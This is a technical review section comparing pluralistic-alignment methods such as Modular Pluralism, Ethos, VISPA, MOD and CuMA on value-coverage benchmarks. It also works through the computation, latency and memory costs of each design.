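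These results support the method for adapting a reward model, but less clearly for representing communities. The Reddit categories were academic, professional, cooking and fiction, so the 84.8% measures specialisation by subject, and two people who disagree about euthanasia would send the router the same question. Wang and colleagues tested their experts mainly on predicting choices between finished answers, and didn't test them for steering an answer token by token. They also used the adapted scores to train language models, which won 53.0% of comparisons on creativity and 52.0% on scientific rigour, against 45.5% and 44.5% for models trained on the unadapted scores.

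### Does pluralism require control at inference time?

MOD, PAD and recombined reward experts all let people set the balance between values after training. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that this should be a central goal of the field. It reasons that people want AI systems to pursue several objectives that often conflict, and that developers can't retrain a large model for every preference, so the balance has to be adjusted when the model is used. The paper also distinguishes objectives that users may trade against each other from constraints that should stay fixed. Training would supply reusable representations of both, and the system would adapt to each user within the constraints.

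The argument against retraining a model for each balance of objectives is strong, because five objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 already give 1,001 combinations. But developers don't necessarily need separate experts to avoid this retraining. Rewards-in-Context varies the balance with a single model, and Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, also train for objectives whose weights can vary at inference time.

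Not every pair of objectives needs a control that lets users trade one for the other. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained models at several weightings of helpfulness and a second quality. In data scored by people, the more helpful answer was the less correct one in only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both qualities at every weight. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore call offering users a choice between them "a false choice". The more helpful answer was the less concise one in 77% of pairs, and the models had to trade helpfulness against concision.

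Such conflicts are hard to measure. In data scored by GPT-4, every model got worse on the second quality, even though the two qualities had seemed compatible before training. When Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed repetition in the models' long answers, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, so at least part of the apparent conflict came from how the models wrote. Each model was trained only once and scored only by reward models, but the result is a good reason to check for such effects before giving users a control.

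A weakness of weighted mixing is that it treats safety as an objective that others can outweigh, rather than as a constraint. Suppose a safety expert gives a harmful token a probability of 0.001 and a second expert gives it 0.90, with one harmless alternative. At equal weights, the product gives the harmful token a probability of about 9%. If the user lowers the safety expert's weight to 0.1 and raises the other's to 0.9, the figure rises to 78%. Shi and colleagues show that a negative weight reverses an objective, so that an expert trained to be harmless makes the answers more harmful. Wang and colleagues warn that adapting a reward model to individuals could bypass safety constraints. A true constraint would have to remove unacceptable answers before the user's weights apply.

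People with different values will disagree about what belongs on the list of constraints. In the transfusion case, some people consider the patient's consent non-negotiable and others consider preserving life non-negotiable, and no recommendation can satisfy both. Even safety rules may not be universal. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) treats safety requirements as varying with context and proposes adapting models to them at inference time. Tsoi and Dönmez see the choice of which trade-offs to expose as a governance question and would leave it to the people affected.

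The position paper's argument works well for steerable pluralism, but a user who states no preference gives the system no weights to use. For this case, *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes improving the objective that the answer currently serves worst, as MaxMin-RLHF does during training. This still produces a single compromise, whereas Overton pluralism calls for a range of views. A developer can train a model to present that range without adding any control over weights.

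## Do value experts beat a single model that is prompted or steered?

A pool of community models is worth building only if one ordinary model can't do the same job with better prompting or steering of its internal states. In the original tests of Modular Pluralism, the single model was given only one general sentence asking for diverse views. Researchers have since built two stronger alternatives, Ethos and VISPA, and compared them with Modular Pluralism on contested health questions. In those comparisons, Modular Pluralism usually covered fewer values than its main model did alone, although it still improved predictions of how opinion is distributed.

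### Roles and steering vectors in place of community models

Ethos, the system introduced in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, follows the same procedure as Modular Pluralism but replaces the six community models with six roles written for each question. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes the roles, giving each a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stake in the matter. One role, a "Public Health Steward", values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian and speaks for public health systems. Qwen2.5-7B then writes a comment of about 180 words from each role for the main model to use. Ethos doesn't require collecting a community's texts or training a model on them, but the views it uses are DeepSeek-R1's predictions of what such people think.

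*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) produces the comments by activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal states as it runs to change its behaviour. It starts from a pool of 31 values: ten basic human values from psychology, six cultural dimensions, seven moral theories, four labels from AI safety research, and four ideas, such as karma and honour, that Western value lists tend to omit. For each question, an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, scores how relevant each value is, and VISPA keeps the top six. For "Destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer", these were benevolence (0.94), justice (0.91), virtue ethics (0.89), harmfulness (0.86), utilitarianism (0.85) and achievement (0.85).

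A small model, by default LLaMA3-8B, then writes one comment per value, with a different vector each time. To find the vectors, the researchers use pairs of texts that describe the same scenario but take opposite stances on the value. At each of layers 10 to 25, they train a linear probe, a small classifier that estimates from the hidden state h whether the text expresses the value:

P(h) = σ(w·h + b).

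The vector v is w divided by its length ‖w‖, which is the direction in which this probability rises fastest. While the model writes, VISPA replaces h with

ĥ = h + εv,

where ε is the smallest push that brings the probe's probability up to a threshold P₀. If the probability is still below the threshold, this works out as

ε = (log(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w·h − b) / ‖w‖.

Suppose w·h + b is −1, so the probe gives a probability of 0.27, and ‖w‖ is 2. To reach a threshold of 0.9, w·h + b must rise to about 2.2, so ε is (2.2 + 1)/2 = 1.6. A hidden state that already passes the threshold gets no push. Zheng and colleagues steer towards one value at a time because mixing several vectors in one text dilutes them and makes the output unstable.

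VISPA contains value experts in the broad sense, because each value vector is a component specialised to one value. But a single frozen model writes all six comments, and developers train only the probes.

### How many values an answer covers

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) built the health benchmark that both competing methods use. They took existing collections of moral situations and survey questions and had a language model select the contested health items. People checked a tenth of the selected items and judged 80% of that sample to be about health. The coverage test has 1,649 situations, each with a list of about seven values. For "Abstain from vaccination", the list includes health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. An entailment classifier scores the answers, as in the original coverage test.

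Zheng and colleagues took their rivals' VITAL scores from the two earlier papers. Neither they nor the Ethos researchers included the prompted baseline. With that baseline restored from the figures of Shetty and colleagues, the coverage scores in percent are:

| Main model | Plain | Prompted | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
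| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| Average | 26.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 | 29.9 | 36.4 |

Modular Pluralism scored below the plain model on six of the seven main models. VISPA scored above it on all seven, and Ethos was best on both Qwen models. The prompted baseline, which only adds one sentence to the prompt, beat Modular Pluralism on every main model and Ethos on four of the seven. VISPA beat the prompted baseline on all seven, but by only 2 to 3 points on five of them. On average, the added sentence achieved almost half of VISPA's improvement over the plain model.

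Two inconsistencies make the ranking of Ethos and VISPA less certain. For Qwen2.5-14B, *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* gives Ethos a coverage of 42.7% in its main results and 25.5% in a later comparison that appears to use the same set-up. If the lower figure is right, Ethos did worse than the plain model there. VISPA's text gives the same entailment classifier as the earlier papers, but its list of models gives a different one for this test. If the list is right, the borrowed scores would not be comparable with VISPA's own, because a change of classifier almost doubled Modular Pluralism's coverage in the original tests.

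### Following a named value and matching a spread of opinion

VITAL's other tests are health versions of Modular Pluralism's original ones. Two measure steerable pluralism: the three-way value test, where guessing would be right about a third of the time, and the opinion test with named American groups. Two measure distributional pluralism by the Jensen-Shannon distance, on international surveys and on moral dilemmas. Averaged over the same seven main models, the results are:

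| Test | Plain | Prompted | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values (accuracy, %) | 53.5 | 53.3 | 44.1 | 45.7 | 55.0 |
| Opinions (accuracy, %) | 53.8 | 52.6 | 46.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| International surveys (distance, lower is better) | 0.369 | – | 0.318 | 0.263 | 0.254 |
| Moral dilemmas (distance, lower is better) | 0.302 | 0.259 | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.202 |

In the steering tests, Modular Pluralism improved on the plain model in only two of the 14 combinations of test and main model, Ethos in three and VISPA in seven. VISPA helped weak models most, raising value accuracy for all three that scored below 50% on their own but lowering it for three of the four that scored above 65%. Similarly, in the original one-expert baseline, a comment from a 7-billion-parameter model made ChatGPT less accurate.

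The quality of the comment writer appears to explain much of this. When Ethos replaced Qwen2.5-7B with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 as the comment writer, average accuracy in the opinion test rose from 49% to 59%, and ChatGPT's rose from 50% to 74%. But with a comment writer that strong, the main model may just be copying a better model's answer.

VISPA's small lead in the value test may come from the wording of its prompt. Zheng and colleagues replaced a multiple-choice question with a request to comment on how the value relates to the situation. In a version of VISPA that used ten fixed values, the new wording raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 52.9%. With the old wording, which the rivals used, VISPA would have been about level with Ethos.

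All the multi-comment systems do better on the distributional tests. Modular Pluralism was closer to the target than the plain model in 13 of 14 cases, so this part of its original advantage carried over. With every main model, it beat Ethos on moral dilemmas but lost to it on international surveys.

However, these gains may mostly repair damage from preference training. Shetty and colleagues also tested the same seven models before their assistant and preference training. Without any comments, these earlier versions had an average distance of 0.172 on the moral dilemmas, better than any system in the table. The target in that test is an even split whenever a dilemma is ambiguous, which favors a model that has never become overconfident. A developer who wants to simulate a survey could therefore try the untuned model first, if it is available.

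Zheng and colleagues also ran two newer main models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. VISPA had the best coverage with both, at 37.8% against 32.4% for plain Gemma and 38.2% against 23.0% for plain Qwen. But the plain model scored highest in three of the four steering comparisons. Gemma-3-12B got 72.5% of the value questions right on its own, 63.1% with VISPA and 46.2% with Modular Pluralism. Both main models are small and date from 2025. These results suggest that a current flagship model would probably gain even less from the comments of an 8-billion-parameter helper model, but the papers didn't test this.

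### What the extra comments contribute

Ethos and VISPA change several things at once: the main model reads more text, the text mentions values explicitly, and the comments take different sides. The papers' ablations give some idea of which of these changes matter.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the main model, the plain model covered 32.4% of the values, while Ethos covered 38.0% with one role, 40.4% with two, 43.7% with three and 44.3% with six. One role therefore gave almost half of the improvement that six did, and having more than three barely helped. The descriptions of the roles mattered at least as much as their number. Six roles defined only by a name, a core value and a right or duty reached 36.4%, less than one fully described role. Ethos also prompts the comment writer to include "2–3 core moral values" and "specific rights or duties", and VITAL's lists consist of values, rights and duties.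 Some of the gain may therefore come from asking for the kind of item that the test counts.

In VISPA, the selection step made little difference to coverage. Across six main models, coverage averaged 36.7% with the six selected values, 34.7% with six random values, and 36.3% with the ten basic human values used for every question. Selection helped more in the distributional tests. Another ablation replaced the value vectors with random ones. With LLaMA3-8B as the main model, coverage fell from 30.7% to 12.3%, below the plain model's 18.9%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the vectors carry information about values. That is plausible, but random vectors can also lower coverage by making the text worse.

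Testing whether steering beats prompting would require comparing the steered comments with comments from the same LLaMA3-8B prompted to argue from each value. The published ablations don't include this comparison, or one with six unsteered comments. They also don't equalise computation, because the plain and prompted models write one answer while the other systems get six comments first. A fairer baseline would have a single model write six drafts from different standpoints and then combine them. This might work reasonably well, since Zhang and colleagues found that models produced many more of the missing views when asked for several responses with diverse values.

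### Why the original gains did not carry over

Modular Pluralism raised ChatGPT's coverage by almost ten points in the original tests but lowered it by almost nine on VITAL, even though VITAL draws the situations and values for its coverage test from Value Kaleidoscope, the same dataset used in the original coverage test.

Stronger main models can't fully explain the reversal, because it appears with several models used in both tests. LLaMA2-13B, for example, gained about 12 points in the original test but lost between 4 and 5 on VITAL. The reversal is also unlikely to be due to chance, given the 1,649 situations.

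About half of the drop from 29.4% to 14.8% has nothing to do with health. Ethos reran Modular Pluralism on the original situations, with LLaMA2-13B as the main model, and measured 22.2% instead of the published 29.4%. The score fell another 7.4 points on VITAL. Differences in settings or software could explain the lower score in the rerun, but nobody has identified the cause. The rerun also didn't include a plain model, so it doesn't show whether Modular Pluralism still improves on that baseline.

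Ethos and VISPA both did better than Modular Pluralism on the original datasets. With LLaMA2-13B, Ethos covered 30.0% of the values and VISPA covered 30.3%. Their steering accuracy was 37.7% and 37.3%, against 34.5% for Modular Pluralism, and their distances were 0.38 and 0.25, against 0.56. The 0.56 is strange, because Modular Pluralism's distances on VITAL's questions from the same two collections were 0.25 and 0.31 with the same main model. Zheng and colleagues say they re-ran the baselines for this comparison, but the scores for Modular Pluralism and Ethos match those in the Ethos paper to the last digit, which is very unlikely for freshly generated text.

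The results on VITAL suggest that different training texts would not have helped much, even though the community models were trained on political news and Reddit posts and may know little about medical ethics. Across the benchmark, their comments together covered 47.8% of the listed values, more than any final answer in the table. When Shetty and colleagues replaced the community models with health-related roles played by Mistral-7B without further training, six roles covered 44.2% and ten covered 49.4%. Using community models for continents instead of political leanings raised the coverage of the final answer by at most 2.5 points. The comments did miss relevant values in one situation, "donating a kidney when i have only one", where none of the six mentioned autonomy or religious belief and the final answer left them out too.

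Most of the loss seems to happen when the main model writes its summary. The six comments are much longer than one answer, which makes high coverage easier. But Modular Pluralism's final answers were also shorter than the plain models', averaging 8.5 sentences against 12.7. Shetty and colleagues noticed that the main model packed several arguments into one sentence, which the classifier may fail to recognise. They also suspect that the main model favours comments in certain positions in the prompt. Per sentence, Modular Pluralism covered more values than the plain model for seven of their eight main models. This comparison favours short answers, since later sentences tend to repeat values already mentioned, but it shows that the result could depend on length. Setting the same length for every system would be an easy way to test this.

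Summaries can't explain the steering results, because in steering the main model selects one comment instead of combining six. Weak comment writers are a better explanation, and the gains with DeepSeek-V3 support it. Only the distributional procedure kept its gains, and it uses neither a summary nor a single selected comment.

### What the coverage score leaves out

The coverage score counts values, whereas Overton pluralism is about the range of reasonable answers. An answer can mention many values and still take only one side. In a published VISPA example about wearing a mask during a pandemic, the final answer discusses utilitarian reasoning, moral duty, autonomy and the social contract. All four sections favour masks, including the one on autonomy, which states that autonomy doesn't justify imposing risks on others. The plain model's answer is less elaborate, but it mentions that some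 people object because of discomfort or concern for personal freedom. Zheng and colleagues praise their answer for being decision-focused, which is good in advice but isn't the aim of Overton pluralism.

Human judgments partly support the coverage results. Zheng and colleagues showed two postgraduate volunteers pairs of answers to 100 VITAL situations and asked which better reflected pluralistic values. VISPA won 84% of the comparisons with the plain model and lost 14%. It won 65% and lost 34% against Modular Pluralism, and it won 55%, lost 15% and tied 30% against Ethos. The annotators' agreement was moderate. The study did not include a prompted model, which is the cheapest alternative, so it doesn't show how people would judge one.

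Modular Pluralism did much better against VISPA than the plain model did, so the volunteers may have seen it as more pluralistic than the plain model, although the coverage scores suggest the opposite. But in the human evaluation by Shetty and colleagues, Modular Pluralism had no clear advantage over any baseline and did worst against the prompted model. Having more judges compare the two directly on the same answers would settle this more convincingly than another automatic score.

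It is also unclear whose views the lists of values represent. Wu and Bodhwani count a study as evidence of Overton pluralism only if it specifies a human population whose views define success. Just four of the 70 works in their survey qualify. Their table lists Modular Pluralism and VITAL under steerable and distributional pluralism, where both use survey data, but not under Overton pluralism. By this standard, a coverage of 36% shows that an answer touches on about a third of a list, but gives little information about how many people would find their own view in it.

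### Worked examples in place of experts

A single model can also be steered with examples. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) use few-shot comparative regression to choose, from several existing responses, the one that best fits a user's profile. The profile gives a target between 0 and 1 for each attribute, such as care or respect for authority. For each attribute, the model reads a definition, a scoring scale and five similar scenarios that people have already scored. It then writes its reasoning and scores all the candidate responses together. A fixed rule picks the response whose scores are closest to the profile in Euclidean distance.

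Suppose a user wants high care (1) and low deference to authority (0). If response A scores 0.8 and 0.6 on these attributes, its distance from the target is √(0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.63. Response B scores 0.6 and 0.1, so its distance is √(0.4² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.41, and the system selects B even though A shows more care. The language model is not given the user's target and only describes the responses, which limits the influence of its own preferences on the choice. The same scores can also be reused for every user. Six attributes with seven levels each give 117,649 possible profiles, and a method that writes the profile into the prompt would need a new run for each.

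Adams and colleagues tested this on 336 moral questions with chatbot responses, scored for six moral foundations, and on 500 general prompts whose responses people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. They compared their method with a model given the target profile in words and with Kaleido, a model trained to judge how values bear on situations, and so a value expert in the broad sense. They report that their method aligned more accurately than either as the number of attributes increased. A general model with good examples can thus judge values better than a specialist.

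The method has a narrower purpose than Modular Pluralism, and Adams and colleagues didn't compare the two. It can't write an answer that is missing from the candidates, and it needs scored examples that cover every level of every attribute. The researchers also chose the combinations of numbers that make up the profiles, so matching a profile doesn't show that any real group would accept the response.

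## How much computation, delay and memory does each design add?

The test scores of Modular Pluralism, Ethos and VISPA don't measure the computation needed to generate their six comments. The model sizes and the number of tokens are enough for a rough estimate of this extra computation, at 2 operations per active parameter per token. The estimates below are worked examples, not published results. They leave out attention and assume that a model processes each prompt from scratch.

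### Counting the operations

Suppose a system has six experts with 7 billion parameters each and a dense main model with 70 billion. A user asks a 100-token question and gets a 300-token answer. Each expert's comment is 150 tokens, or a little over 100 words, which is within the range of the examples Feng and colleagues publish.

Without experts, the main model processes 400 tokens at 140 billion operations each, which makes 56 trillion.

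In Overton mode, each expert reads the question and writes a comment. This involves 250 tokens at 14 billion operations per token, or 3.5 trillion operations per expert and 21 trillion for all six. The main model then processes the question, 900 tokens of comments and its own answer, which together come to 1,300 tokens and take 182 trillion operations. The total is 203 trillion operations, about 3.6 times the plain model's.

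Steerable mode takes more computation because the main model runs twice. It first reads the question and all six comments to choose one, then reads the question again with the chosen comment and writes the answer. The two steps involve 1,000 and 550 tokens respectively, and together they take 217 trillion operations. With the experts' 21 trillion, the total is 4.25 times the plain model's.

With one routed expert, the main model first reads the question and picks an expert, which takes 14 trillion operations. The expert then writes one comment, which takes 3.5 trillion, and the main model uses the comment to write its answer, which takes 77 trillion. The total is 1.7 times the computation of a plain answer, or about 1.4 times if a very small router picks the expert instead.

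Distributional mode needs a different baseline because the main model answers a survey question with only one token. Without experts, the model would need about 14 trillion operations. With six experts, it processes the question six times, each time with a different expert's comment, and the total rises to 232 trillion.

| Design | Experts (trillion operations) | Main model (trillion operations) | Total (trillion operations) | Multiple of the plain model |
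|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0 | 56 | 56 | 1 |
| One routed expert | 3.5 | 91 | 94.5 | 1.7 |
| Overton | 21 | 182 | 203 | 3.6 |
| Steerable | 21 | 217 | 238 | 4.25 |
| Plain model, one-token answer | 0 | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| Distributional, one-token answer | 21 | 211 | 232 | 16 |

Most of the extra computation in Overton mode comes from the main model. Reading the 900 comment tokens takes 126 trillion operations, six times as many as the experts need to write them. This is easier to see in a formula. Let q, c and a be the lengths of the question, each comment and the answer. If there are k experts with E parameters each, and the main model has M active parameters, the cost relative to the plain model is

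1 + kc/(q + a) + kE(q + c)/(M(q + a)).

The second term, 2.25 in the example, is for reading the comments, and the third, 0.375, is for the experts' own work. The second term doesn't contain M, so a larger main model can't reduce it. Even with an infinitely large main model, Overton mode would take 3.25 times as much computation as a plain answer. The third term grows as the main model shrinks. If the main model also has 7 billion parameters, the third term rises to 3.75 and the total to 7 times the computation of a plain answer.

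The increase in computation depends heavily on the length of the texts. Feng and colleagues let each comment run to 512 tokens, and six comments of that length would multiply the computation in the 70-billion example by 9.6. The relative increase is smaller when the question and answer are long. If the user submits a 2,000-token document and receives a 1,000-token reply, six 150-token comments multiply the computation by only about 1.7.

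### Do VISPA and Ethos need less computation?

In the example, VISPA takes 24 trillion operations to write its six comments, compared with 21 trillion for Modular Pluralism. VISPA's comments come from a model with 8 billion parameters, and the main model still has to read them all. Zheng and colleagues, however, criticise Modular Pluralism for the substantial computation it requires and present VISPA as a way to avoid the overhead of a pool of models.

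Choosing the values adds a little more computation. If the entailment model that scores VISPA's 31 values has 0.4 billion parameters and each pair of texts is 130 tokens long, the scoring takes about 3 trillion operations. Overton mode would then take about 3.7 times as much computation as the plain model, slightly more than with Modular Pluralism. Steering adds almost no computation, because adding a vector to a hidden state takes only a few thousand operations per layer.

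VISPA saves training and memory instead. For a model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, the vectors for 31 values in 16 layers take up about 4 megabytes at two bytes per number. Six complete 7-billion-parameter models would take up 84 gigabytes, but the original Modular Pluralism can use much less because its community models are adapters on a single Mistral model and can share one 14-gigabyte copy of its weights.

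Ethos probably needs the most computation of the three if it writes new roles for every question. It writes them with DeepSeek-R1, a sparse model with 37 billion active parameters that reasons at length before it answers. Producing 2,000 tokens for one question would take about 148 trillion operations, more than 2.5 times as many as the complete plain answer takes, and writing the comments would add more.

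### The claim that small experts add little

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes more compute than prompting, but argue that several 7-billion-parameter models add little to the compute of a main model with hundreds of billions of parameters. They estimate the increase for GPT-4, using the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3's largest version because GPT-4's size isn't public. Six experts have 42 billion parameters in total, and 42/405 gives "10.4% compute" on top of the main model's.

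This estimate counts only the experts' computation. With the token lengths in the example, the experts add less than estimated, about 6.5% of the plain model's computation, because each expert processes 250 tokens and the plain model processes 400. But the main model also has to process the comments, which adds another 225%. The total is 3.3 times the plain model's computation, not 1.1 times.

Their estimate of 1.7% (7/405) extra computation for steerable mode is also flawed, because it counts only the most suitable community model. In the method they describe, the main model chooses among finished comments, so all six experts must run first. With a 405-billion-parameter main model, this takes about 3.9 times as much computation as a plain answer. Choosing an expert from its description would avoid most of that work, but this is the weaker one-expert baseline.

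The argument is weaker still for sparse main models, since their computation depends on active parameters. For a sparse model with 400 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active, six experts would add 42/50, or 84%, by Feng and colleagues' method. With the token lengths in the example, the experts add 53% and reading their comments adds 225%, as before, so Overton mode takes about 3.8 times as much computation as a plain answer. For Mixtral 8x7B, which has 13 billion active parameters, the multiple is 5.3.

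A system with a higher multiple can still use less computation in total. The sparse model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 151 trillion operations for an Overton answer with six experts, while a dense 405-billion-parameter model needs 324 trillion for a plain answer.

The 10.4% does give a good estimate of the increase in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the main model's weights take up 810 gigabytes and six separate experts add 84. The memory a sparse model needs depends on its total number of parameters, so the increase is also near 10% for the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model.

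### How long the user waits

Total computation and delay can differ widely. The delay estimates here assume that each model has its own processor, which fetches 3,000 gigabytes of weights per second and performs 400 trillion operations per second. An expert takes almost 5 milliseconds to write each token and about 0.7 seconds to write a comment. The 70-billion-parameter main model takes about 47 milliseconds per token, so a 300-token answer takes 14 seconds.

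Overton mode requires 3.6 times as much computation as the plain model. The plain model produces its first token after about 0.05 seconds. In Overton mode with the experts running in parallel, the experts take 0.7 seconds to generate their comments, and the main model needs about 0.35 seconds to read them with the question. The first token therefore appears after just over a second, 20 times as long as with the plain model. The complete answer takes 15 seconds, only 7% longer than with the plain model.

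These figures assume comments of equal length. If one expert writes 512 tokens, the other five are idle until it finishes, and the experts' stage takes 2.4 seconds. If all six write 150 tokens but take turns on one processor, the stage takes 4.2 seconds.

Using a single routed expert saves much more computation than time. The main model takes about 0.05 seconds to choose the expert, the expert takes 0.7 seconds to write its comment, and the main model takes another 0.1 seconds to read the question and comment. The first token appears after about 0.85 seconds, not much sooner than with six experts running in parallel. Steerable mode takes only about 0.1 seconds longer than Overton mode, although it uses the most computation of the three.

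A pool of experts also has its clearest advantage in delay when compared with a single model that works through several perspectives by itself. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model writes 900 tokens of its own notes on different views and then answers in the same pass. It processes 1,300 tokens using 182 trillion operations, 10% fewer than Overton mode. But writing the notes one token at a time takes 42 seconds, while six small experts can write the same amount of text in parallel in 0.7 seconds.

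Developers who rent a proprietary main model pay by the token, and providers generally charge less for the tokens a model reads (input) than for those it writes (output). If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the plain answer costs as much as 100 + 5 × 300 = 1,600 input tokens. In Overton mode, the main model's cost rises to 1,000 + 5 × 300 = 2,500 input tokens. If the experts' tokens cost a tenth as much as the main model's, they add 510, which brings the total to 3,010, or 1.9 times the cost of the plain answer. The developer's bill therefore rises by much less than the number of operations.

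### Several models for every token

In multi-objective decoding (MOD), every expert processes every token, so three experts of 7 billion parameters each need three times as many operations as one, or 16.8 trillion in the example instead of 5.6 trillion. MOD has no comments to read, which is the step that requires the most computation in Modular Pluralism. But its experts have to be good enough to write the final answer, whereas community models only write comments for a larger model.

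The user can see the first token before any expert has finished a text, but all the experts must predict each token before any can begin the next. With three experts on one processor that fetches 3,000 gigabytes per second, the maximum speed drops from about 214 tokens per second to 71. On separate processors the experts can work simultaneously, but they must exchange predictions 300 times for a 300-token answer, while Modular Pluralism needs to pass the comments on only once.

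Each MOD expert also keeps its own cache of the conversation. The size of a cache per token is

2 × (number of layers) × (key or value numbers per layer) × (bytes per number),

where keys and values are the two kinds of intermediate results that attention reuses. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers of each kind, so at two bytes per number it needs about 0.52 megabytes per token. A conversation of 4,000 tokens takes up 2.1 gigabytes for one model and 6.3 for three. If 20 users have conversations of this length at the same time, the caches grow to 126 gigabytes, three times the 42 gigabytes that the experts' weights occupy.

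In Modular Pluralism, the server can delete an expert's cache as soon as the expert finishes its comment, so only the main model has to keep the 900 extra tokens in its cache. Those tokens take up about 0.3 gigabytes per user for a model built like Llama-2-70B, which stores fewer keys and values per layer.

### CuMA's measured delay

Judging by the number of operations, sparse adapters should add very little delay. In the rank-8 version of CuMA, the two adapters that process each token amount to about 0.1% of the base model's parameters, and the router to a little over 1%, so the expected slowdown is little more than 1%.

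Sun and colleagues measured a much larger one. They ran Qwen3-8B on a single RTX PRO 6000 graphics card, with one request at a time, and averaged three runs:

| Method | Peak memory (GB) | First-token delay (ms) | Throughput (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 15.4 | 45.5 | 44.2 |
| DoRA | 15.5 | 46.8 | 43.1 |
| P-Tuning v2 | 15.8 | 48.2 | 42.5 |
| MixLoRA | 16.5 | 105.4 | 36.5 |
| HydraLoRA | 16.4 | 112.2 | 35.8 |
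| CuMA, rank 8 | 16.2 | 124.5 | 34.8 |

DoRA is a variant of LoRA, and P-Tuning v2 trains prefix vectors for each layer. Neither has a router. Compared with plain LoRA, CuMA takes 2.7 times as long to produce the first token, generates 21% fewer tokens per second and uses 5% more memory.

Users would notice CuMA's lower throughput more than its first-token delay. At these rates, a 300-token answer takes about 6.8 seconds with LoRA and 8.7 seconds with CuMA. Only 0.08 seconds of the difference comes from the first token, and the other 1.8 seconds comes from slower generation after it.

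Sun and colleagues attribute CuMA's added first-token delay to encoding the user's profile and to routing, but the profile can explain only a small part of it. CuMA adds 79 milliseconds to LoRA's delay, while MixLoRA and HydraLoRA, which have no profile encoder, add 60 and 67. At most 12 to 19 of CuMA's 79 milliseconds therefore seem to be specific to its use of demographics, and the rest comes from choosing among adapters.

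The added delay probably comes from the number of separate steps rather than the amount of arithmetic. CuMA places adapters on two matrices in each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. At each of these 72 places, the software has to select adapters, send the tokens to the right ones, run several small multiplications and combine the results. Each step takes time to start, however small the calculation. The overhead is about 6 milliseconds for each token the model writes, but 79 milliseconds for the prompt. The prompt figure may be higher because its tokens together need all eight adapters. Better software might therefore remove much of the delay without changing the method.

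LoRA's speed also suggests that the software had room for improvement. The weights take up about 16 gigabytes, and the card can read roughly 1,600 to 1,800 gigabytes per second, depending on its version. This would allow about 100 tokens per second, more than twice what LoRA achieved. On a better-optimised system, the fixed routing overhead would take up a larger share of the time.

Sun and colleagues report that CuMA uses only 0.8 gigabytes more memory than LoRA, but its profile encoder has 0.6 billion parameters and would alone need about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. They may have encoded the profile beforehand, kept the encoder off the graphics card or stored it in a more compact format. If they encoded the profile beforehand, the 124.5-millisecond figure leaves out the encoding that a new user's first question would need.

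Sun and colleagues didn't profile the rank-64 version, which scored best on their alignment tests. Its extra adapter parameters would add about 0.4 gigabytes, but the number of steps would stay the same. If those steps cause most of the delay, it shouldn't be much slower. Its lead in accuracy was small, so a developer could choose the version with known timings and lose little.

### HoE and the methods it competes with

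Li and colleagues compare a wider range of designs. They align Llama-2-7B with three objectives and report the time for a complete answer relative to a single ordinary model:

| Method | Relative time | Stored parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged expert weights | 1.0 | 7.48 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.0 | 7.64 |
| HoE | 1.23 ± 0.2 | 7.64 |
| Args | 2.02 ± 0.2 | 14 |
| MetaAligner | 2.04 ± 0.3 | 14 |
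| PAD | 2.98 ± 0.5 | 14 |
| MOD | 3.10 ± 0.3 | 7.48 |

MOD's figure agrees with the operation count, since three experts sharing the same hardware should take about three times as long as one. PAD's figure is at the upper end of the "two to three times" that its developers reported. That agreement is reassuring because Li and colleagues had to write their own version of PAD when its code wasn't available.

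Args uses reward models to adjust each choice of token. In a separate overview, Li and colleagues list it as needing more than one pass per objective, which would mean a relative time above 3 for three objectives, but the measured time is only 2.02. The measurement may have used one reward model instead of three, since the 14 billion stored parameters are only enough for the language model and one reward model of the same size.

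MetaAligner has almost the same relative total time as Args, but a user would wait longer to see the start of the answer. MetaAligner uses a second model to revise the first model's answer, so the user sees none of the final text until the whole first draft is written. Modular Pluralism causes a similar wait because its comments must be written first. Args can show each token as soon as it is chosen.

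HoE was 23% slower than the ordinary model. Llama-2-7B has about 6.7 billion parameters, so HoE's four adapters account for roughly 0.9 billion of its stored parameters. With three adapters active, the model would perform about 10% more operations. As with CuMA, the measured slowdown is larger than the estimated increase in operations, although the margin of error includes 10%.

That margin also affects the claim that HoE could handle at least 12 objectives before its running time doubles, which Li and colleagues extrapolate from measurements of three experts. If three active experts add 23%, each adds about 8%, and the time doubles at around 13 experts. If three add 43%, the upper end of the reported range, the time doubles at seven experts. The extrapolation also assumes that each new expert adds the same amount of time. A test with 12 active experts would be more convincing.

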